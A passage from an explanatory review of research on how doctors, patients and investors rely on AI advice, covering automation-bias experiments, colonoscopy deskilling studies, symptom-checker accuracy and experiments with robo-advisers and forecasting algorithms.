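The ratings fit this explanation. In the second experiment, physicians who gave the drug more often rated it as more effective, and the link was strongest for the "lowly sensitive" patients (a correlation of 0.57). The correlation can't show which came first. The result is too large to be bad luck. With 60 patients, chance could easily have made the useless drug look 10 or 15 points better than it was, but that is far short of 47 or 68, and about as many physicians would have seen results that made the drug look harmful.

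Only the physicians in the first experiment rated the AI itself, once, after the last patient. The average rating was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". The ratings did not predict how much the labels influenced a physician's use of the drug, so even physicians who thought poorly of the AI seem to have followed it.

Neither experiment included physicians who saw no labels, or who saw the same labels attributed to a person, so the results can't show how much of the effect was due to AI. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, in experiments that did not attribute the classification to an AI. They also concede that deferring to the labels may have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease, and in real hospitals they are right to assume that somebody has tested a classification before they see it.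 This is a better defence of their first few decisions than of the ratings they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

### Errors that outlast the adviser

The chance that a check finds an error depends on the user's skill, which can change. If long use of an adviser cuts the share of errors the saver's checks find from 40% to 20%, the value of checking an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time falls from $200 to $100. She then has less reason to check, and checking less may weaken her skill further.

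Vicente and Matute tested whether the AI's effect lasted after its labels were removed. In their second experiment, participants who had seen the labels classified another 25 samples without them in the same session. They had misclassified 35% of the problem samples with the labels. Without them, they still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for participants who had worked alone throughout. In the third experiment, the rate fell only from 37% to 33% when the labels were removed.

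This could have happened because participants became inattentive and needed time to take control of the task again, or because they learned a wrong rule from the AI. The pattern of errors favours the second explanation. Inattention should also have produced errors on samples with the opposite mix of colours, which were just as hard to read but which the AI had classified correctly. Participants who had used the AI got only 1% or 2% of these wrong after it was gone. They also tended to extend the AI's mistake to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the classification rule could not settle. In the third experiment, they classified an average of 3.72 out of five such samples in the direction of the AI's error, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

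Working alone first did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. In the third experiment, half of the participants did 40 samples unaided and got only 7% of the problem samples wrong. When the AI was switched on, their error rate rose to 37%, the same as for participants who had used it from the start. Many participants followed the AI even though 81% of those in the experiment said they had noticed that it made mistakes.

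The participants were students and online volunteers doing a task they had learned minutes earlier, and the unaided phase followed immediately. An experienced doctor can draw on years of practice when an adviser is wrong, but may also use the adviser for years. We can't tell from these experiments whether the prior practice or the prolonged use matters more.

### Deskilling in colonoscopy

Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability through long use of an automated aid. Researchers have looked for it in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

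Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed software to mark possible polyps on the screen. After installation, the date of an examination determined whether doctors used the software. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months or so before installation with unassisted ones from the three months after, when the same doctors were using the software on other days. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

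The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, such as weight loss or bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less focused and less motivated when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when detection software was on.

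The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed around the end of 2021 could have caused the drop. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the four centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before installation to 1,382 after it, including 734 with the software on. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the adjustment can't rule this out because the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. The doctors may also have worked faster, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took.

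The examinations with the software on add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the earlier 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. Randomized trials have found that such software raises the rate by about eight percentage points on average. If the patients had stayed the same and the doctors had merely slackened on days without the software, the rate with it on should have risen well above 28.4%. Either a change in the patients or a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for would have lowered both rates. Budzyń and colleagues favor loss of skill, and add that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already worsened from using it.

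They also raise regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, fell by 12 points. Regression could explain why the best centres fell furthest, but it can't explain a drop across all four unless their combined starting rate was unusually high. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. Sánchez calls the result a "signal", meaning that it suggests a hypothesis without establishing it.

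The closest thing to a replication, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no deskilling. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a simpler measure that needs no laboratory result.

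| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. For the experienced doctors, however, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so an effect nearly as large as the one in Poland is still possible.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so deskilling might be temporary. A third study, by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, makes this less convincing because its doctors' unaided work did not get worse while they were still using AI. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes how the study followed 53 doctors for three years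 at a centre that performed colonoscopies both with and without AI. Doctors who began with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving in their unaided examinations, and the others showed no significant change.

That study also has weaknesses. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed its results, acknowledges that the study covered a single centre and that the research team included developers of the software. Doctors may also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide some deskilling. The three studies leave deskilling in colonoscopy possible but unproven, and the Polish figure of six points is a poor basis for predicting what will happen elsewhere.

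### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Doctors who learned to find polyps before AI arrived can lose that skill, and trainees who have always had AI may never acquire it. Researchers can detect a loss by comparing doctors with their own earlier performance. Trainees have no earlier skill to lose, and may even improve while learning less than they would have without AI, so researchers need to compare them with similar trainees who learned without it.

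In Pedersen and colleagues' study, the detection rate of inexperienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, rose by almost eight percentage points with AI. The researchers expected the gain to last after they removed the AI, but it did not. The later rate was 36.3%, compared with 31.9% at the start, but the mix of doctors had changed. The three with the lowest starting rates did 299 of the group's 678 examinations in the first phase and only 56 of 476 in the last. When the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (1.03 times as high, with a confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.34). Even this estimate may be too high, because it does not adjust for the patients, who were older in the last phase and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, both of which make polyps more likely.

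So the AI helped these doctors find polyps but didn't measurably improve their own ability to find them. Their first and last phases were an average of 17 months apart, long enough that one might expect a junior doctor to improve. The AI held back their learning if they would have improved without it, but did no harm if their skill had already levelled off. Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after the first 300 colonoscopies, which makes the second explanation plausible. Their own study can't settle the question because it had no comparison group of trainees who never used AI, and three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

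*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on measures of colonoscopy quality than doctors who had trained conventionally. This is the right comparison for judging whether training with AI affects skill, but the study relied on existing records and included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the result.

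Trainees may also learn more from AI assistance in colonoscopy than in other medical tasks. The software draws a box around a suspicious spot, but the trainee still has to steer the camera, look at the spot and decide what it is. Each box helps the trainee learn what polyps look like. A trainee who asks a chat assistant for a list of possible diagnoses gets the list without doing any of the reasoning. Results from polyp detection are therefore weak evidence about whether junior doctors who rely on chat assistants will learn to diagnose.

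A robo-adviser's customers get little practice at choosing investments. Those who previously managed their own money can lose knowledge they already had, while someone who opens an account at 22 may reach 50 without ever having chosen between shares and bonds. She could still learn by reading her statements and watching the account through a bad year. To find out whether these customers learn less, researchers would have to test their knowledge when they join and again years later, and compare them with similar people who invest for themselves. A single survey couldn't settle this, because people who know little about investing may be the most likely to choose a robo-adviser.

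Users may be better off without this practice. People who learn to invest by making their own mistakes can lose a lot of money, and a customer whose service invests better than she would doesn't need to know how to rebalance a portfolio. She still needs to know that money for a house deposit shouldn't be mostly in shares a year before she buys, because the account will stay as it is until she changes her answers.

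## What wrong AI advice does to medical judgement

In the summer of 2025, researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's medical advice and measured how much worse physicians in Pakistan did with it. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), describes errors meant to be subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor, so accepting them would count as over-reliance.

All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional reference sources and, if they wanted, ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half got the recommendations unchanged, while the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who didn't know which advice each participant had received, scored the answers on the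 list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians scored an average of 84.9% with unchanged advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

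These averages understate the effect of wrong recommendations because they include three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the physicians with flawed advice chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors, 29 percentage points below the other group. The averages also include physicians who never looked at the advice. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes medical research for doctors. If the errors had no effect on the rest, they lowered accuracy by about 41 points among those who did consult it.

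The course didn't prevent this, but it may still have helped. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it, so nobody knows how untrained physicians would have done.

The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so the difference between the groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice. If these physicians would have scored 80% alone, flawed advice lowered scores by about 7 points and unchanged advice raised them by about 5. If they would have scored 75% alone, flawed advice lowered scores by less than 2 points, and most of the difference came from unchanged advice helping the other group.

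### Would a colleague's mistake do the same damage?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source has this effect, so the trial does not isolate automation bias. A physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter may also start looking for evidence that fits it. To demonstrate automation bias, researchers would have to show that physicians are less likely to accept the same error when it comes from a person.

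Two more groups could settle the question if they read the same recommendations, right or flawed, but believed that an experienced colleague had written them. If flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points when attributed to ChatGPT and by 10 when attributed to the colleague, automation bias would account for the 4-point difference. A fifth group with no advice would provide the missing baseline. The trial would also have to be much bigger, because with 22 physicians in each group, the margin of error on that 4-point difference would be about 8 points.

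Why physicians follow wrong advice makes no difference to a patient with the wrong diagnosis, but it does affect the choice of remedy. Teaching physicians about the machine's faults may help if they defer to advice because a machine produced it. But if any ready-made answer influences them, they need to form their own view before seeing advice from a machine or a person.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already run most of this comparison with chest X-rays. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases with advice that was right in six and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

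Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points among the radiologists and 38 among the other physicians. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but labelling it as AI advice made no significant difference to accuracy in either group.

The result supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu but does not rule out some automation bias, because each physician saw only two wrong recommendations. For the internal and emergency physicians, the published estimates are also consistent with a gap between right and wrong advice up to three times as large (in odds) under one label as under the other.

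Gaube and colleagues also report that some physicians were consistently susceptible to wrong advice. Among the radiologists, 27.5% misdiagnosed both of the cases with wrong advice and 28.3% got both right, so as a group they got about half of these cases right. But if every radiologist had a 50% chance of getting each case right, a quarter would get both wrong and a quarter would get both right by chance alone. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that some doctors are more gullible than others, and none of the personal characteristics the researchers recorded predicted who would be misled.

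A follow-up study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), gave physicians only correct advice. Labelling the advice as an AI's rather than a colleague's raised accuracy by about 3 points among radiologists and 4 among internal and emergency physicians. Neither difference was statistically significant by itself, but the label's effect was significant when all 222 physicians were analysed together. Physicians may therefore give an AI's advice slightly more weight than a colleague's, which would reduce their accuracy when the advice is wrong. The label's effect was small, however, compared with the 40-point difference in accuracy between correct and incorrect advice in the earlier experiment.

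Changing the label also doesn't reproduce how doctors normally get advice. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, the researchers' account of the 2021 experiment, notes that doctors often consult a colleague after looking at the case themselves, and then discuss it. Software may show its answer before the doctor has assessed the case, and may be harder to question. It could therefore mislead doctors more than colleagues do, even if doctors trust both equally. This difference has shrunk since 2021, because doctors can now discuss a case with a chat assistant for as long as they like.

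### How much experience protects

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that seemed to come from a new AI product. In fact there was no AI. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all right, so that the radiologists would find the system credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

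| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right. Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists then got fewer than half of the mammograms right. A hospital that checked its staff only while the software was working well could easily conclude, wrongly, that it didn't need its senior radiologists.

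*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* makes a cleaner comparison, because the same nine readers judged 20 brain scans both with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when they saw the mark. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. But each percentage rests on only 30 readings, too few to establish that experts are immune, and the mammogram results suggest they aren't.

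Readers can also miss a cancer because the AI didn't mark it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Such omission errors are probably harder to prevent than acceptance of false marks, because the reader has no mark to check.

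In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) found much smaller effects among 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Participants first decided whether X-rays of hands and arms showed anything wrong. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, followed by its diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 hospital examinations in the study.

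Correct AI feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall, by 9.6 among students and by 4.3 among qualified radiographers. Students also reported more often than radiographers that the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds (33% of the time, against 19%).

Everyone answered before seeing the AI's feedback, so the help from right feedback can be measured separately from the harm from wrong feedback. The two effects differ by about 18 points, and almost three-quarters of that difference is help. A trial that didn't collect unaided answers, such as the one in Pakistan, could have measured only the 18-point difference.

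However, the harm may be due to chance, since Rainey and colleagues report a statistically significant change only when the AI was right. Participants were right only 52% of the time before they saw any feedback, hardly better than guessing, perhaps because many viewed the X-rays on a phone. The published averages are also hard to reconcile, because the gain for everyone together (8.4 points) is larger than the gain for either the students (4.4) or the qualified radiographers (7.5). The study is better evidence that feedback can help and harm in the same session than it is of the size of either effect.

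### What planted errors do to the estimates

In the trial in Pakistan and the mammogram study, as in many experiments on reliance, the advice was wrong far more often than it would be in a real product. If a tool were wrong 2% of the time, a physician would need about 150 cases to see three errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) therefore again used flawed advice in three of six cases to test ways to make physicians more careful.

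The average loss in such a trial is roughly the share of cases with wrong advice multiplied by the average loss on those cases. For first-choice diagnoses in the first Pakistani trial, that is 0.5 × 29, or about 14 points. If physicians reacted the same way to a tool that was wrong 2% of the time, the average loss would be about 0.6 points. The 29-point loss on wrong-advice cases is more useful to a hospital than the 14-point average, because the hospital can multiply it by its own tool's error rate.

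But physicians may be more alert when errors are frequent. In Rainey and colleagues' study, the average trust rating fell by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5 after three examinations, so experiments could underestimate how often a doctor with a more reliable tool would accept a mistake. They could also overestimate it, since participants know no patient will suffer and may take less care than at work. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

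The harm also depends on which cases the AI gets wrong. In Gaube and colleagues' first experiment, wrong advice did some of the most harm in two cases where the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lung, places that X-ray readers often overlook. Rainey and colleagues used an AI's real mistakes, which happened to be on easier examinations. Without the AI's help, participants correctly read 62% of the examinations it got wrong and 49% of those it got right. Doctors can often correct a tool that fails on easy cases, but they will probably miss its errors on cases that they also find difficult.

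Experiments also include far more disease than normal practice does. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined how this affects radiologists, using equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer. In the MASAI screening trial, radiologists found only about six cancers per 1,000 women. Radiologists who have seen cancer in half the images have more reason to search the next one carefully when the software marks nothing than radiologists in a screening clinic, who may not see a cancer all day.

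Finally, judging an AI tool requires estimating how much its right advice helps as well as how much its wrong advice harms. By Rainey and colleagues' figures, feedback does more good than harm if the AI is right more than 26% of the time, or 42% for students. These thresholds are low mostly because the participants did poorly alone. If right advice instead raised an expert's score by 2 points and wrong advice lowered it by 27, the tool would have to be right 93% of the time for the gains to offset the losses.

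### Where AI help improves diagnosis

Trials with real patients avoid this problem because their results reflect both the software's mistakes and how its users respond to them. In MASAI, AI support increased the number of cancers detected and reduced the radiologists' workload. But the radiologists might still have missed cancers that the software hadn't marked, as the readers in the eye-tracking study did.

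Many of those missed cancers should appear later as interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. In the completed trial, Sánchez reports, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the confidence interval suggests that AI support is unlikely to raise the rate by more than 18%. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Some radiologists may well have relied too much on the software, but if so, it helped them find more cancers than their over-reliance caused them to miss. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the detected cancers would never have caused harm.

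Detection software has a similar benefit in colonoscopy. In a trial of 685 patients, it raised the share in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Most of the gain in the smaller trial came from adenomas under 10 mm. Neither trial followed patients to see whether fewer of them developed cancer.

Chat assistants have a weaker record. Goh and colleagues asked 50 physicians to work through complex written cases with conventional reference sources, and gave half of them GPT-4 as well. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with GPT-4 had access to better answers than their own but made little use of them, which looks more like under-reliance than over-reliance. Goh and colleagues suggest that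 some physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later results are somewhat better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks, and other work suggesting the benefit may be larger for physicians with AI training. All the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had such training. The unchanged advice may therefore have helped the physicians who read it considerably. If so, less of the 14-point difference was due to harm from the wrong advice.

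In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) asked 185 second-year medical students to rank the possible diagnoses for a case, use a chatbot, and rank them again. The ranking became more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. Those who had done worst alone gained the most. Students whose accuracy had changed in either direction reported more influence from the AI than those whose accuracy had not. Apparently they noticed that it had changed their minds but could not tell whether the change was for the better.

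Evidence from working clinics is scarcer. In a 2026 trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists, researchers checked whether physicians were just adopting its assessments. They trained a classifier to distinguish clinical notes written by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't, and it did little better than guessing. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes this as strong evidence that physicians did not adopt the chatbot's content directly. The result is evidence against wholesale copying, but a physician who caught every mistake could leave the same notes as one who never read the chatbot's report, and a few wrong assessments that slipped through would be hard to detect in an average.

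Sánchez offers a plausible reason why AI helps more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. Screening software marks a spot that a radiologist can check in seconds by looking at it. Checking a chat assistant's conclusion, which comes in fluent prose, takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis from scratch. No trial has compared the two kinds of advice directly, so this remains a hypothesis.

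### Patients, and the facts they leave out

A patient who asks a chat assistant about chest pain has no scan to recheck and often doesn't know which facts matter. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chat assistants' advice on how urgently to seek care, cites a poll in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a professional. It also cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Nearly one in five were about the user's own symptoms or condition, and such questions became more common in the evening and at night, when doctors are harder to reach.

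In a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and more care than necessary in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. The study used written cases, so these errors were not caused by users leaving out information.

Real users sometimes forget a detail or don't realize that it is important. Suppose someone having a stroke types "I feel dizzy" and leaves out that one arm has gone numb. The assistant suggests water and rest, which may be reasonable advice for dizziness alone, and the user stays at home. Questioning the answer might not have helped, because it fits everything the user wrote. If another user mentions the numb arm and accepts the same answer, the failure is different, because that user supplied the right facts and had a reason to doubt the advice.

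Whether warnings or follow-up questions help more depends on how often users leave out important information. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users who all need emergency care, 600 describe their symptoms fully, and the assistant tells 95% of them to go to hospital. The other 400 leave out something important, and it tells only half of them to go. In total, 770 get the right advice and 230 the wrong advice. A warning that led users to reject 30% of the wrong answers and none of the right ones would raise the number who go to hospital from 770 to 839. Follow-up questions that raised the number of full descriptions from 600 to 900 would raise the number who go to 905, without making anyone more sceptical.

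Researchers can tell the failures apart by giving the assistant the full text of a case, then having a person describe the same case to it in conversation. If the assistant gets the case right only with the full text, information was lost in the conversation. If it gives the right advice in conversation but the person doesn't follow it, the person has under-relied on it. To find over-reliance, researchers can check whether people follow wrong advice when the facts in front of them contradict it.

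*SymptomAI* (2026) addressed the problem of missing facts by randomly assigning 13,917 US users of the Fitbit app to one of five ways of discussing their symptoms with a language model. In some, the model was instructed to ask follow-up questions, while in another the user guided the conversation. The researchers expected that at least one of the questioning versions would more often include the right condition among its first five suggestions. This is a good test of whether questions draw out useful facts, but when the list includes the right condition, a user can still rely on the model too much by acting on one of the other four.

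People without medical training may also find it harder to question an answer once the assistant has explained it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, describes research in which physicians used an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to let it replace theirs. Teaching patients to distrust only reassuring answers would be a mistake, because ChatGPT Health also sent many people to a doctor when they could have stayed at home. A patient who always follows the more alarming advice will spend a lot of time and money on unnecessary visits.

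## How investors and savers respond to automated advice

Bad financial advice is harder to identify than a wrong diagnosis, which researchers can check against the patient's actual disease. Two competent planners may recommend different portfolios to the same saver, so researchers studying bad financial advice need examples that almost any planner would reject.

The Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) describes an experiment in which Canadian adults split a hypothetical $20,000 between shares, bonds and cash. Three questions about their age, their attitude to risk and when they would need the money first sorted them into growth, balanced and conservative investors. Everyone except a control group then received a suggested split from an invented firm. The Commission, which is Ontario's securities regulator, wrote this advice with the Behavioural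 Insights Team, a research organisation. Participants got the suggestion from a person called Alex, from Alex using an AI tool, or from an AI tool called Kai.

The sound suggestions followed standard principles, with more shares for people who could afford the risk. The unsound ones were for growth investors to hold very few shares and conservative investors to hold mostly shares. The experiment had 7,771 participants in two waves, and the main analysis covers 4,834 of them. The table shows the percentage in shares that the firm suggested and the average percentage that participants chose.

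| Investor | Sound suggestion | Choice after it | Choice without advice | Choice after unsound suggestion | Unsound suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 80% | 63% | 57% | 50% | 15% |
| Balanced | 60% | 47% | 41% | 35% | 20% |
| Conservative | 20% | 28% | 35% | 45% | 75% |

Unsound advice moved all three groups in the wrong direction. Compared with the control group, participants shifted 17% to 29% of the way towards the unsound suggestion and 26% to 47% of the way towards the sound one. These figures resemble the weight of advice, but they compare groups because participants made no choice before the advice. Conservative investors, who had the most to lose, put an average of $9,000 in shares after unsound advice, $2,000 more than similar people without advice. A 30% fall in the market would have cost them an extra $600.

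The commission reports that participants deviated 74% less from sound suggestions than from unsound ones. Much of this difference reflects what people would have done anyway, rather than an ability to recognize bad advice, because the control group's choices were also closer to the sound suggestions, even though that group never saw them. The commission measures the distance between two allocations by adding up the squared differences between them. On this measure, the control group's average choice was closer to the sound suggestion than to the unsound one by 83% for growth investors, 70% for balanced investors and 19% for conservative investors.

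This measure had already proved misleading in the first wave. The unsound suggestion in that wave put 20% in cash, which happened to be about what participants wanted, and they deviated 14.5% less from it than from the sound one. For the second wave, the researchers cut the cash in the unsound suggestion to 5%, the same as in the sound one. Trust ratings were no better at distinguishing sound advice from unsound, since the largest difference between any two groups was 2.8%.

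Participants followed suggestions most closely when they came from Alex using an AI tool. They deviated 8.9% less from these, and 3.5% less from Kai's, than from Alex's unaided suggestions. Neither difference was statistically significant. The first had a p-value of 0.037, below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers had set a threshold of 0.0125 because they were making four comparisons. The effect of the source also did not depend on whether the advice was sound. As in the chest X-ray experiment, calling the adviser an AI seems to matter much less than what it recommends. A human adviser might have more influence in real life, though, since participants had never met Alex and had no money at stake.

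### Following a forecaster known to be worse

Participants in Ontario had no information about the adviser's record. In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024) told 288 Osaka University students how accurate an algorithm was, and many still followed it when it was worse than they were. The students looked at charts of a company's share price over 12 months and forecast the price 30 days later. They then saw the algorithm's forecast and submitted a final forecast of their own. Half of them learned at the start that the algorithm missed the true price by 4.9% on average, and the other half that it missed by 18.4%. Some students also practised on ten charts first and learned that they missed by about 8% on average.

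When students could submit any number, those who hadn't practised moved 52% of the way towards the good algorithm and 47% towards the bad one, a difference that could be due to chance. An error of 18.4% means little to people who don't know whether their own is 5% or 30%. These students rated their own forecasts as slightly less accurate than even the bad algorithm's. Students who had practised and learned their own error moved 44% of the way towards the good algorithm but only 17% towards the bad one.

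Even 17% was too much, because it made their forecasts worse. Tse and colleagues see this as excessive reliance, but the students' behaviour was more reasonable than it looks. Averaging two forecasts can cancel out some of their errors, even when one forecaster is worse. If the errors are independent and neither forecaster tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight on the algorithm is

a² / (a² + b²),

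where a is the student's typical error and b is the algorithm's. With errors of 8% and 18.4%, this gives 0.16, almost exactly the weight that students used. Since their forecasts got worse, the algorithm's errors probably did not meet those conditions, but the students had no way to know this.

Relying on the algorithm was harder to justify in a second task, where students could submit only their own forecast or the algorithm's. Students who had practised still chose the bad algorithm's forecast about 20% of the time, and their average error rose from 6.6% to 7.8%. Switching made sense only if they could tell which charts the algorithm would forecast better than they would, and evidently they couldn't. They may not have tried very hard, since the extra error would have cost a student less than 100 yen.

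The same task also produced some under-reliance. Students who had practised had learned that the good algorithm forecast better than they did, yet they chose its forecast only 48% of the time, compared with 62% for students without practice. Practice seems to have made students more confident in themselves whichever algorithm they had. This helped students with the bad algorithm and did not significantly worsen the forecasts of those with the good one.

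### Why investors also turn good algorithms down

Most participants in a longer experiment chose not to use an algorithm that would have improved their trading. In *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2023), 409 people, mostly students at the University of Pisa, traded three fictitious shares three times a day for three weeks. They traded alone for one week and with an algorithm for another, and when they could choose between the two in the third week, only 36.7% chose the algorithm.

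Each share was in either a good state, with a 70% chance of rising in each round, or a bad state, with a 30% chance. It stayed in the same state between rounds 80% of the time, so a share that had just risen was more likely to rise again. The best simple strategy was to keep winners and sell losers. Many investors do the opposite, a habit known as the disposition effect. One version of the algorithm estimated the chance that a share was in the good state, then bought or kept it if the chance was above 50% and sold or avoided it otherwise. The other version blocked trading. Both versions acted only every second round.

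The active algorithm used the best available strategy, but its decisions were right only 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for not trading at all. Over a week's 63 decisions (three shares in each of 21 rounds), luck typically shifts the success rate by about six percentage points, so no participant could reliably have seen the algorithm's advantage in that time.

Participants seem to have judged by luck instead. They had plenty of feedback, but most of it was noise. Among the quarter who had been least successful on their own, 46% chose the algorithm, compared with 31% of the most successful quarter. When the algorithm's success rate had been in the lowest quarter, only 25% of participants chose it, compared with between 37% and 45% otherwise.

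Some studies find too much reliance on automated advice and others too little. Whether the alternative is a person or the investor's own judgement doesn't explain the difference, because results vary even when algorithms are compared with people. Tse and colleagues describe work by Dilek Önkal and others in which people relied less on a stock forecast when it came from an algorithm than when it came from an expert. In Ontario, the source of the advice made no clear difference. In a 2022 study by Felix Holzmeister and others, investors were more willing to delegate decisions to an algorithm than to a human.

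Two other differences between the tasks are more likely explanations. The Osaka students received one forecast at a time and kept control of the answer, whereas some of the Pisa traders had to give up control for part of a week. The students also got no results during the main task, while the traders could see every eight hours whether the algorithm had lost them money. This fits the earlier finding that people become less willing to use a model after seeing it make mistakes. No experiment has varied both features at once, so their relative importance is unknown.

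Over-reliance and under-reliance can also come from the same habit. Someone who moves their estimate halfway towards every forecast, like the Osaka students who hadn't practised, will rely too much on a bad algorithm and often too little on a good one. Researchers will conclude that this person is gullible if they test only bad advice, or stubborn if they test only good advice.

### What happens when the client does nothing

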